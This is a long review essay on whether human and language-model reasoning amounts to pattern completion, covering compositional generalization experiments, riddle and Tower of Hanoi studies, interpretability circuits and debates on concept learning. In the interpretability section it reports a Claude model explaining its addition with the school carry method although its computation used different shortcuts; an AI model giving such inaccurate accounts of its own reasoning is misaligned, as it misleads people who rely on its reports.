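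Networks needed less data when Chang and colleagues trained them to produce the intermediate results before the answer. The exponent for three hops fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data requirement by about 3.4. The exponents for two, three and five hops became almost the same. Chang and colleagues explain that a chain of thought turns one long task into a series of single steps. This fits the view of Rumelhart and colleagues that working on paper lets people replace a hard problem with a series of easy completions.

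Written steps did not solve every problem, though. In another task, the second token affects the answer both through the intermediate result and directly. Travel works like this if the means of transport determines both which town people reach by noon and what they can do from there. Someone who drove from Leeds and someone who took the train from London may both be in York, but only the driver has a car, so "Leeds by car" and "London by train" are not interchangeable. A pattern matcher can swap only fragments that lead to the same town by the same means of transport, so it has to learn about York separately for drivers and for rail passengers.

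The networks failed in this way. They did not generalize fully even when trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible examples, and a network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. One network reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed separate internal codes for the same intermediate result, depending on the second token. Written steps reduced the problem but did not remove it. Chang and colleagues suggest that this failure could be one reason language models have had trouble with planning, where an early choice often affects later steps in more than one way, but they did not test this on planning tasks.

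### New combinations that are not new functions

Tests of compositional generalization check whether a system can handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found that many such tests are easier than they look, because a new combination of steps may do the same thing as an old one.

Pruthi and colleagues trained transformers to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or picking the most frequent letter. Picking the most frequent letter of "banana" gives "a", and so does sorting the letters and then picking the most frequent one. The two sequences compute the same function, so Pruthi and colleagues call them composition equivalent. Some equivalences hold only for some strings. Keeping the vowels and picking the most frequent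 letter gives "a" for "banana" in either order. For "little", keeping the vowels first leaves "ie" and then "e" (ties go to the earlier letter of the alphabet), while picking the most frequent letter first gives "l", which is not a vowel, so nothing is left.

Pruthi and colleagues compared direct models, which learned only from final answers, with step-by-step models, which also learned from intermediate results. When every operation was a random one-to-one substitution of letters, no two sequences of operations computed the same function, and direct models got none of the new sequences right, even with only two operations. When they added an operation that does nothing, many new sequences became equivalent to old ones, and direct models got nearly everything right.

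They then varied the overlap directly, using the more natural operations. They counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of strings, or if a chain of such matches linked them. Direct models got 4% of new sequences right when none had an equivalent in training, and 70% when all did. The low cut-off matters because a 95% cut-off left weaker equivalences between the training and test data, so direct models got 84% of the supposedly non-equivalent sequences right.

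Performance also depended on module coverage, the extent to which each operation occurs in the same positions, and next to the same other operations, in training and testing. Step-by-step models were close to perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, but both they and direct models did worse as the positions of the operations shifted between training and testing. A step-by-step model may therefore have learned what an operation does where it usually occurs without being able to use it in every position.

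Chang and colleagues studied which inputs a learner can generalize to within a single task, and Pruthi and colleagues studied which new tasks it can perform. Both found that networks trained only on final answers generalize about as far as the equivalences in their training data allow. The step-by-step results are more encouraging for the reductive claim, because those models combined familiar operations into functions that were new to them, as long as the operations appeared in familiar places.

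The evidence from a larger model is suggestive but less controlled. Pruthi and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose a lot when the training data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only a little otherwise. Replacing the programs' names with random strings did not remove the effect. A few functions improved without any known equivalents in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause, because real programs differ in many ways at once.

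### Generalization beyond the coverage

People often go beyond k-coverage. A child who has learned that the order of the numbers makes no difference in multiplication can infer from 17 × 23 = 391 that 23 × 17 is also 391, without having met the second sum or anything interchangeable with it. Chang and colleagues place two such mechanisms outside pattern matching:

- **Using a property of a function.** The learner relies on something that holds for all inputs, for example that their order does not matter or that one of them never affects the result.
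- **Reusing an operation.** The learner applies the same function at different points in a task. Anyone who has learned who Anna's mother is can use the fact both to find Anna's grandmother and to find the mother of Anna's brother's sister, wherever in the chain it comes.

They regard this list as preliminary. They also use their definition to explain the "reversal curse", in which language models that had learned "A is B" could not infer "B is A". The training data contained no pair of interchangeable fragments connecting the two statements. Negation is similar, because the rule that "not p" is false whenever p is true applies to every statement, including those that no training set contains.

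A defender of the reductive claim will reply that these are patterns too. "Order makes no difference" is a regularity in the multiplication table, and a learner can pick it up from examples such as 3 × 8 and 8 × 3. The learner can then represent each problem as an unordered pair, so that 23 × 17 exactly matches 17 × 23. Reuse is a regularity across positions, and a network designed to apply the same weights at each step can use it.

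This reply has some force, because it would be odd to count "Ben's aunt can replace Anna's mother" as a pattern but not "23 × 17 can replace 17 × 23" only because the second is more general. But as in the exclusive-or example, the match is trivial once the code is in place, here an unordered one. If the learner acquired that code from experience, the interesting part of the explanation is how it did so. The defender also gives up the boundary that made the strict definition testable, and has to say where the new one lies.

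Psychologists have had a similar argument about rules and similarity. *The rules versus similarity distinction* (2005) proposes a single account of both. Hahn (2005) objects in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?* that the proposal turns evidence into a definition. Researchers used to treat certain behaviour as evidence that people were following rules. If "rule" is defined as that behaviour, the behaviour can no longer be evidence about the process behind it, and the original question is dropped without an answer.

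A single theory can still be informative if it distinguishes what a learner computes from the algorithms it uses. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum argues that rules and similarity are both special cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs hypotheses by how well they explain the examples. The theory explains which rules people abstract, how they measure similarity, and why their generalization looks rule-based in some situations and similarity-based in others. Tenenbaum adds that the distinction between rules and similarity may still be useful for describing the algorithms that approximate Bayesian learning. A defender of pattern completion could make a similar argument, but would need an equally definite theory of when people generalize as if they were following rules and when they do not.

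### What a testable version has to specify

The ingredient claim is in no danger of being empty, since someone could show that a certain task involves no partial matching at all. The machinery and full-explanation claims are in danger, because a defender can always redescribe an apparent exception. To rule that out, the defender has to settle four things before the results are in:

1. **The representations.** The defender must state which code the system uses, give evidence that the system has it, and explain how the system came by it. A code that someone picks to fit each task explains nothing.
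2. **The match.** The defender must say whether stored items have to fit exactly or only more or less, and how much evidence the system needs before it treats two things as interchangeable.
3. **The operations around the match.** If the system repeats its completions, writes down intermediate results or has a controller that chooses among them, the defender must say which of these belong to pattern completion.
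4. **The limit.** The defender must name problems on which a pattern completer should fail or make a particular mistake, such as translating "kite" as "kitten".

Pattern matching in Chang and colleagues' sense meets these demands better than any other version here, but it is false as a full explanation of human thought. People use general properties, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in multiplication, to solve problems that swapping fragments could not. If any regularity counts as a pattern, no counterexample is possible. A version that is both true and informative has to lie between these two, and would probably explain how a learner discovers general properties and when it fails to. It would have to predict when people and language models lose track of a problem's structure and rely on its familiar content instead.

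## Whether people and language models reason from content or from structure

In "Chicago is north of Ali", the structure is the relation "north of" and the content is the city and the person. Someone who reasons from structure should do just as well when a painting replaces Chicago, but someone who matches the whole problem to familiar patterns may do worse, because people give compass directions for cities far more often than for paintings. Studdiford and Lupyan tested people and language models on everyday problems to see which description fits them.

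### Everyday causes and effects

Each of the 433 problems is a very short story with a blank and two options for filling it. In some, the reader fills in the outcome of an event, and in others its cause. For example, the options for "Ali bumps the BLANK. The glass breaks" are "glass" and "lamp". In January 2025, Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 online participants 55 problems each. They also gave the whole set to 46 language models.

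People chose the right answer 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of problem:

| Kind of problem | Example | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object | Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet? | 92% |
| An action leaves an object alone | Ali fills the sink. Is the empty glass on the table wet? | 79% |
| Front, behind, left or right of a distant place | Ali faces away from Chicago, then turns 180 degrees | 75% |
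| Front, behind, left or right of a nearby thing | A painting is to Ali's left, and Ali turns left | 67% |
| Compass direction of a distant place | Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around | 64% |
| Compass direction of a nearby thing | A box is east of Ali, and Ali turns around | 58% |

In the last two rows nothing changes, because turning around does not move Chicago or the box. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that Chicago brings to mind a landscape in which north stays put, while a painting brings to mind a room, where people rarely think in compass directions. If so, "in front of" and "behind" should be easier with nearby things. Studdiford and Lupyan write that they were, but the paper's averages are the reverse, 67% for nearby things and 75% for distant ones. The paper's list of sample problems also wrongly marks "west of" as the right answer for the box. If the scoring contained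 the same mistake, it would account for part of the drop for nearby things.

Other problems differ by a single word and don't depend on directions. When the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models correctly answer that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table, both often still choose "warmer". If the story instead states that the soup got colder and asks where it was, people correctly choose the table. People seem to know the relevant facts but often fail to use them when predicting the soup's temperature from its location.

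In a further set of problems, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people answered that it would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. A score so far below chance can't come from carelessness. It may come from pattern matching, since stew belongs on a stove and coffee often cools on a table. But readers also expect every sentence of a story to matter, so they may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. The researchers accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous and ask only which answer is more likely.

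Many of the problems that people found hard were also hard for the models. The closest match to people was gemma-4-12b, a mid-sized model from Google. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, the strength of its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among problems that differed only in the object, the correlation was 0.40, so the model predicts which kinds of problem people find hard much better than it predicts the effect of a particular word. It was right 61% of the time, less often than people.

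Stronger models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, mostly by avoiding mistakes that people made. This result is the hardest to reconcile with a single explanation of human and machine reasoning, because it means that a system can become good at these problems without keeping the human pattern of errors. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the stronger models still match patterns and have learned in training to form abstractions that suit the task, but they could not examine the models' internals to check. DeepSeek-R1 did write longer chains of thought on the problems that people more often got wrong, which is one sign that it also found those problems harder.

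To find out whether people were just guessing, Studdiford and Lupyan gave the test to another 70 people and repeated the questions each person missed. Someone who got a question wrong the first time had 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong again, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

### Switching off parts of a model

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models that produce human-like answers. These are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. The paper sometimes calls them neurons.

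For each problem, the researchers wrote three variants that change the content but not the answer, such as by replacing "painting" with "mountain", and three that change the structure and therefore the answer, such as by replacing "north" with "south". They ran the model on the original problem but replaced one head's output with the output the same head gives on a variant. A head is content-sensitive if its "mountain" output shifts the model's answer more than its "south" output does, and abstraction-sensitive if the "south" output has the larger effect.

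The models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads in gemma-4-12b, its agreement with people fell quickly. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off the same number at random. The difference also held across the 15 top models in the study. Human-like answers in these models therefore depend mainly on content-sensitive heads.

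This result may only show that content-sensitive heads supply the rest of the network with information about what the story is about. They tend to sit in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive heads, and switching them off also did more damage to the models' accuracy. A model that can't distinguish a painting from a stove will stop resembling people however it reasons afterwards. The experiment also involved no human brains, so it can explain why a model answers like a person but not why people answer as they do.

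### Competence, performance and shared errors

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A pianist can know a piece and still hit a wrong note. Defenders of structured mental models can say that people fully understand "north of" but sometimes misapply it. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that such lapses would be sporadic, whereas the errors they found recur and a language model can predict them.

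Their reply rules out guessing, but failures of performance can be regular too. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal every time, even to someone who has measured them, and nobody concludes that this person doesn't understand length. People could likewise misread short stories in a regular way and still understand directions. The researchers accept that someone who gets the painting problem wrong can step back and see the mistake. They also cite earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often called 798 odd. People who make that mistake know the rule but don't always use it, and a complete theory has to explain both facts.

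Similar errors are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can pick up human mistakes whatever mechanism produced them. Some problems may also be harder for any solver because they contain a tempting wrong answer. In the past-tense debate, for example, Pinker and Prince's rule-based learner produced "speaked" at the same stage as a network without rules. Studdiford and Lupyan did rule out the crudest explanation, that the similarity only reflects how predictable the wording is. The models still predicted people's answers after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were and how improbable they were according to a small language model.

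The study is therefore good evidence for the ingredient claim, that pattern matching plays a part in everyday reasoning, but much weaker evidence that pattern matching explains reasoning completely.

### Meaning from the grammatical skeleton

In the soup and stew problems, familiar content misleads both people and models. The nonsense texts of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas show how much a model can do when most of the content is removed.

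One of their tests used a sports article on the day it appeared, so it could not have been in the model's training data. The original reported that an American football player had recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards. In the disguised version, he "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the words "receptions" and "yards", and worked out that a team was offering the player a one-year deal for $12 million. The numbers probably helped, because few activities other than football produce 88 of one thing and 884 of another. But the model got both teams wrong, and it translated a remark that the player had been underpaid as a report that his team had put him on waivers.

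They also replaced every content word in a passage about American law with the word BLANK. Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the main point, that federal law prevails when a state law conflicts with it, but wrote about cigarette packets instead of hearing aids. It also correctly named Massachusetts, which had been blanked out, so the name must have come from the model's memory of the passage or of a similar case.

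These results make it harder to equate pattern matching with associations between words. The models matched frames such as "If a … conflicts with …, the … is …ed", which are structures. A pattern matcher can thus respond to structure when that structure is itself a familiar pattern, as it is in English sentences. The nonsense texts do not test whether it can also respond to structures it has rarely encountered.

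Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present a few examples and promise the full results in a later paper. For 150 other passages, they report only how closely the translations matched the originals on an automatic measure they call rough. They base their comparison with human thought on an analogy with reading blurred or misspelled words, which people do well. People seem to be worse than the models at translating the nonsense texts, and the researchers do not know why.

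### Riddles without the trick

People and models can also make opposite mistakes. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Each of nine models answered all 60 questions ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

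| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

On the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick about half the time and people about 12% of the time. To test the models' memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave each one the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The two models with the best memory reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. Pattern completion causes the error here, because the model gives the remembered answer to the original riddle instead of answering the altered one.

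Fascendini and colleagues find that models follow a riddle's form rather than its content, while Studdiford and Lupyan find that models follow content rather than structure. The results agree despite the seemingly opposite terms, because in both cases a familiar feature of the question leads the model away from what the question requires.

Neither similar nor opposite errors can settle whether people and models share a mechanism. A person who knew hundreds of riddles by heart might also look for a trick where there was none. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the researchers discarded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle but kept the answers from models that had memorized it. In addition, each person saw plain questions and trick questions in the same session, which may have made them more wary, while the models received every question separately.

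All nine models answered without an extended chain of thought and had to give one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore reflect their first responses, not what they could work out with more time. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only ten points. It had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, which lost 63, so memorizing many riddles doesn't by itself prevent a model from detecting that the question has changed.

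### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

We might expect reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, to rely less on familiar features. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third. The solver may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

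All the models solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) and began to fail at around eight (255 moves). Near the size at which they failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. They did no better when the prompt spelled out the procedure.

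The result that best fits pattern matching comes from another puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, though the solution takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing than of the Tower of Hanoi. If so, how hard a puzzle was for the model depended more on its familiarity than on the number of moves it took.

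The paper drew quick replies. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also reported that models that could not list the moves for a large tower could write a short program that printed them for 15 disks. Claude Opus wrote most of this reply, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. But the point about the impossible puzzles was correct. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, along with towers of more than 12 disks, whose solutions might not have fitted into the models' output.

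They stood by their main finding. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, long before the models ran out of space. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) supported this finding in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still had trouble from about eight disks on. But it easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so the puzzle's difficulty did not depend on size alone.

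A sudden collapse also has a mundane explanation. Suppose a solver knows the right procedure and makes a slip on 1% of its moves, whatever the size of the tower. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This solver's accuracy collapses between five and ten disks, although its method never changes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) compares a model of accumulating random errors with language models' actual results. The disks in its test had randomly assigned labels, so the language models could not rely on a memorized list of moves. Their accuracy still collapsed, and the error model fitted the decline.

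Accumulated slips do not explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant error rate does not predict. Slips also do not explain why the chains of thought became shorter. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 without the usual random choice among likely tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. That result excludes one source of slips, but a network can also compute a move wrongly when its output is not random.

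### Newer models and the use of tools

The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* are now well behind the best ones. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi. They again found sharp drops beyond a size that varied with the puzzle. They interpret the sharpness as a sign of heuristics because they assume a model with a real algorithm would decline gradually. But the table above uses the same formula they give for the Tower of Hanoi, and it shows a solver with a correct algorithm declining abruptly. The shape of the decline therefore can't show whether a model used heuristics or an algorithm.

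Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a task that avoids some of these problems. A hidden formula combines many small terms, each depending on a few binary digits. The model receives the terms found so far and new examples of inputs and outputs. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each output, cancel that contribution and identify the next term from what is left. The researchers generate the formulas at random, so the model can't have memorized the solution, and they grade one step at a time, so earlier mistakes can't accumulate.

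The models' accuracy on that one step still collapsed as the number of known terms grew, though the leading models could handle more terms than small ones before this happened. The collapse did not occur when the models could write and run a program. Koplow and colleagues conclude that the models had the information they needed but failed at carrying out a long computation token by token. They cite reported solutions to previously unsolved problems, such as OpenAI's for the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as a sign that models have some ability to reason beyond their training data.

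Other systems avoid the problem by not giving one model the whole job. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system of language models that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues argue that letting models use tools does not answer their criticism. They say that a teacher who sets an integration exam already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. They add that the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the models' training data. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's 15-disk test, but not to tests with random formulas, where the model has to write a program that fits the task.

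People face the same limits. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* takes the Apple results as strong evidence against language models but concedes that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Few would conclude that these people cannot reason. Someone can understand a procedure and still need paper or a machine to carry it out, as Rumelhart and colleagues describe for long multiplication. Critics who make that allowance for people have to make it for models too.

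### Rules and heuristics inside networks

Researchers can also look for the procedure itself. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes several procedures that they have found inside language models.

One of Kelly's examples, from 2022, concerns how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Researchers traced this answer to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining one. The procedure depends on the arrangement of the names and works for many names, as a rule with variables would.

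In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small transformer that had learned a method even closer to a textbook algorithm. They trained it to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorized its training examples and much later began to answer new ones correctly. By then it represented each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles. On a twelve-hour clock, nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours are 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, so nine plus five gives two o'clock. This method uses a general property of addition, so it isn't pattern matching under Chang and colleagues' strict definition.

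Evidence from large language models is mixed. In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how an open model continues sequences that follow a rule such as "the first item returns at the end", the rule in the infants' "ga ti ga". Some early attention heads replace each item with a code for its role in the sequence, later heads predict which role comes next, and the last heads find the item that fills it. These role codes look like variables in Marcus's sense, and the model learned them without anyone building them in.

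The same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the sum, while another determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining these results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1, although its computation was closer to a combination of two learned shortcuts.

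Training on pattern completion can therefore produce general rules, collections of shortcuts, or both in the same network. This supports the machinery claim, since the rules arose in networks trained only to complete patterns. It gives less support to the full-explanation claim, because the geometry of the circle explains why the clock network correctly answers sums that were not in its training data. Fodor would say that such a network implements a classical procedure. The evidence is still limited, however. As Kelly notes, even the most detailed analyses leave much of a network's computation unexplained, and a few circuits do not show how a model reasons in general.

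### Tests that could separate the two accounts

Better versions of these experiments could distinguish a solver that follows familiar content from one that uses structure:

| Test | Favours pattern matching if … | Favours structured models if … |
|---|---|---|
| Give people the soup and painting problems with paper, ample time and a reward for accuracy | Changing the object still changes their accuracy | The object no longer matters |
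| Switch off heads in a model that scores about 90% on these problems | Its right answers depend mostly on the familiarity of the content | Its right answers depend on heads that treat a relation alike for any object |
| Give models the altered riddles with a long chain of thought | They still look for a trick | They answer nearly all of them literally |
| Compare errors per move in puzzles of equal length and branching | Errors increase as the puzzle becomes less familiar | Errors stay the same |

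The test with people matters most for the reductive claim, because that claim covers all cognition, not only machines. If people stopped making mistakes about the stew once they had a reason to check, their first answers would still look like pattern matching, but they would also have an understanding of the situation to check those answers against. A supporter of the reductive claim could describe the checking as more pattern completion, but would then have to explain how people acquired a representation of the scene in which only what is on the stove gets warmer.

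## Where the right representations come from

The reductive claim describes how a system completes patterns once it has a suitable representation, and in most of the examples so far someone had already supplied one. Smolensky chose the roles and how to bind them, and schools teach the layout of long multiplication. But a child who comes to understand that only what is on the stove gets warmer has to form the representation as well as use it. If forming representations is the hard part of intelligence, the reductive claim could be true and still leave most of intelligence unexplained.

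### Fodor's puzzle

Jerry Fodor, who with Pylyshyn argued from systematicity against connectionism, also argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept. The puzzle goes back to his book *The Language of Thought* (1975):

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about which things fall under it and to test that hypothesis on examples.
2. A learner can only test a hypothesis that the learner can already think. Someone learning a made-up word for things that are green or triangular must be able to think "green", "triangular" and "or".
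3. If a concept has no simpler parts, the correct hypothesis has to use the concept itself. If "red" has no simpler parts, the learner must test whether these are the red things, and that takes the concept "red".
4. Therefore nobody learns a concept that has no simpler parts. Learning only combines concepts that the learner already has.

Fodor also held that few everyday concepts break down into simpler ones. He concluded that people are born with most of the concepts they will ever have, and that experience only activates them. Critics often pointed out that these inborn concepts would include "carburettor". Most philosophers reject the conclusion, but they disagree about which premise to give up.

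Pattern completion seems to face the same difficulty, because it fills gaps using only what the code can already express. In the network whose four units stand for pixels, completing patterns will never create a unit for "the pixels alternate".

### How children might build the concept of number

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first premise. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that children build some concepts by a process she calls bootstrapping, in which they do not start from a hypothesis they could already state. Her main example is whole number. Infants can keep track of up to three or four separate objects, and they can tell roughly which of two larger groups has more, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. On Carey's account, children get there in steps:

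1. The child memorizes the counting words in order, like a nursery rhyme. Each word has a place in the list but no meaning yet.
2. The child learns what "one" means, some months later "two", and later still "three". Memory holds a model of a single thing, a pair and a trio, and a word applies to any group that matches its model one to one.
3. The child notices that these words are also the first words of the memorized list.
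4. The child notices a parallel between the list and the groups. Moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the group.
5. The child extends the parallel to the rest of the list, so that "seven" means the size of a group of six after one more object joins it.

Much of the evidence comes from a task in which an experimenter asks a child for a number of toys. Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten, but they give the right number of toys only when asked for one. When asked for any other number, they hand over a random handful. Months later they also get "two" right, and then "three". At around three and a half or four, they can suddenly count out any number they can recite. If children learned the meaning of each word separately, they should learn "five", "six" and "seven" one at a time too.

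Fodor's side replies that step 4 takes for granted an ability that needs explaining. To notice that the next word stands for one more object, the child must already be able to think "one more than". Carey can grant that the child has the ideas of "next" and "one more". Her claim is only that nothing in the child's mind could represent exactly seven before the child connected the two.

Lance Rips and colleagues raised a different objection in 2006. The child's experience with small groups fits ordinary counting, but it also fits a system that starts again after ten, as the days of the week start again after Sunday. Something must lead the child to ordinary counting, and Carey's steps don't explain what. The child's generalization may also be less complete than Carey supposed. Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found in 2012 that many children who could count out any number of toys could not reliably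 say which number results from adding one toy to a box, especially for larger numbers.

A computer model shows what a more exact account might look like. In 2012, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman wrote a program that learns number words in roughly the order children do. It starts with a few operations, such as recognizing a group of one, two or three, taking an object away, moving to the next word in the list, and letting a definition refer to itself. The program weighs how well a definition fits the examples against how long the definition is, with an extra penalty for self-reference. With few examples, separate definitions of "one" and "two" win. With more examples, a general definition becomes worth its cost:

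- If the group has one member, answer "one".
- Otherwise, take one member away, count the rest, and answer with the next word.

This definition covers the whole list, so the program acquires all the remaining words at once. The program's operations could always express that definition, so Fodor could say that it had the concept from the start, but on that view having a concept requires very little. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can in principle generate every game, and it doesn't follow that the beginner knows them all. The useful question is how a learner finds the right combination among so many, and how much experience that takes.

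### Ideas that a system works out for itself

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen takes a similar view of children. His test of general intelligence is whether a system develops ideas itself instead of copying them. In his view, a child who works out what a chair is meets this test, even though billions of people already had the concept, whereas a language model copies the concept from text.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an earlier essay by Benson-Tilsen, argues that a model can combine its concepts in new ways and draw conclusions from them, but that the concepts are fixed and partial and "won't grow or be reforged to fit new contexts". There should therefore be analogies that people can use and a trained model cannot. The essay also warns that a model may write the same correct sentences about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as a person does without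 having the abilities that person would usually have, such as recognizing the same structures in an unfamiliar setting or changing a definition and seeing what follows.

In support, Benson-Tilsen observes that models did poorly on truly novel tasks, that they needed far more data than people, and that a person who had memorized as much as a model would do much more with it. Demski agreed with all three points in 2025 but doubted that these shortcomings were permanent. One reason was the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes through the data, transformers reached the level of GPT-2.

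Demski also asks how far a system could get without originating anything. It might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from what people already know, and then the "inductive closure", which adds whatever one can infer from patterns in that knowledge. Demski cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris. In a related experiment, models given only the inputs and outputs of a hidden function could sometimes write the program for it.

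These results show that a model can draw a conclusion that appears nowhere in its training data. They are weaker evidence that a model can acquire new concepts, because the model already had the concept of Paris and could use the programming language. In Fodor's terms, it found the right hypothesis among those it could express, and even he thought learners could do that.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and new dimensions

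People who complain that models only recombine what they know often put it geometrically, saying that models can fill in between their examples but cannot go beyond them. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) makes this more precise and adds a third possibility. Suppose we know the height of a surface at a few points and want to predict it somewhere else.

- **Interpolation:** the new point is a mixture of the known ones, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the known points lie on a line, the new one lies between them.
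- **Extrapolation:** the new point is not such a mixture, but it becomes one if some weights may be negative or larger than 1. It lies on the same line, past the ends.
- **Hyperpolation:** the new point is not on the line at all, so no choice of weights reaches it.

Ord's examples show that hyperpolation sometimes works, even though the data contain nothing about the missing direction. A lamp near a wall throws a patch of light whose edge is a hyperbola, and a person who sees the patch can infer the whole cone of light in the room.

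Suppose every measurement comes from the line y = 1, and the heights fit √(x² + 1). The 1 looks arbitrary, but if it is really y², the surface is the cone √(x² + y²), which has a height of 5 at x = 3, y = 4. Extending the curve unchanged in the y direction would instead predict √10, or about 3.2. The cone is a good guess because it is simpler than its slice and explains where the 1 came from. Ord also cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2012) in which people generalized this way.

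Ord suggests that AI systems' lack of fundamental creativity is closely tied to their limited ability to hyperpolate. But the distinction is hard to apply to them directly because it depends on the code. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when inputs have many dimensions, a new input almost never lies between the old ones. For example, a new image can lie between 100 known images only if each of its pixels falls within the range of brightness that pixel has in the known images. The chance of this is 99/101 for one pixel. If pixels vary independently, the chance for 1,000 pixels is (99/101)^1,000, or about two in a billion. An ordinary image classifier therefore already does more than interpolate, at least in the pixel code.

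The line between extrapolation and hyperpolation also moves with the amount of data. A hundred images span at most 99 of the 1,000 dimensions, so a new image almost always counts as hyperpolation. With 2,000 varied images, the data span the whole space and hyperpolation is impossible by definition, even though the task is just as creative. Ord also allows for a broader case, in which a learner adds a variable that the data did not include. This case is the important one for the reductive claim because adding a variable amounts to changing the code.

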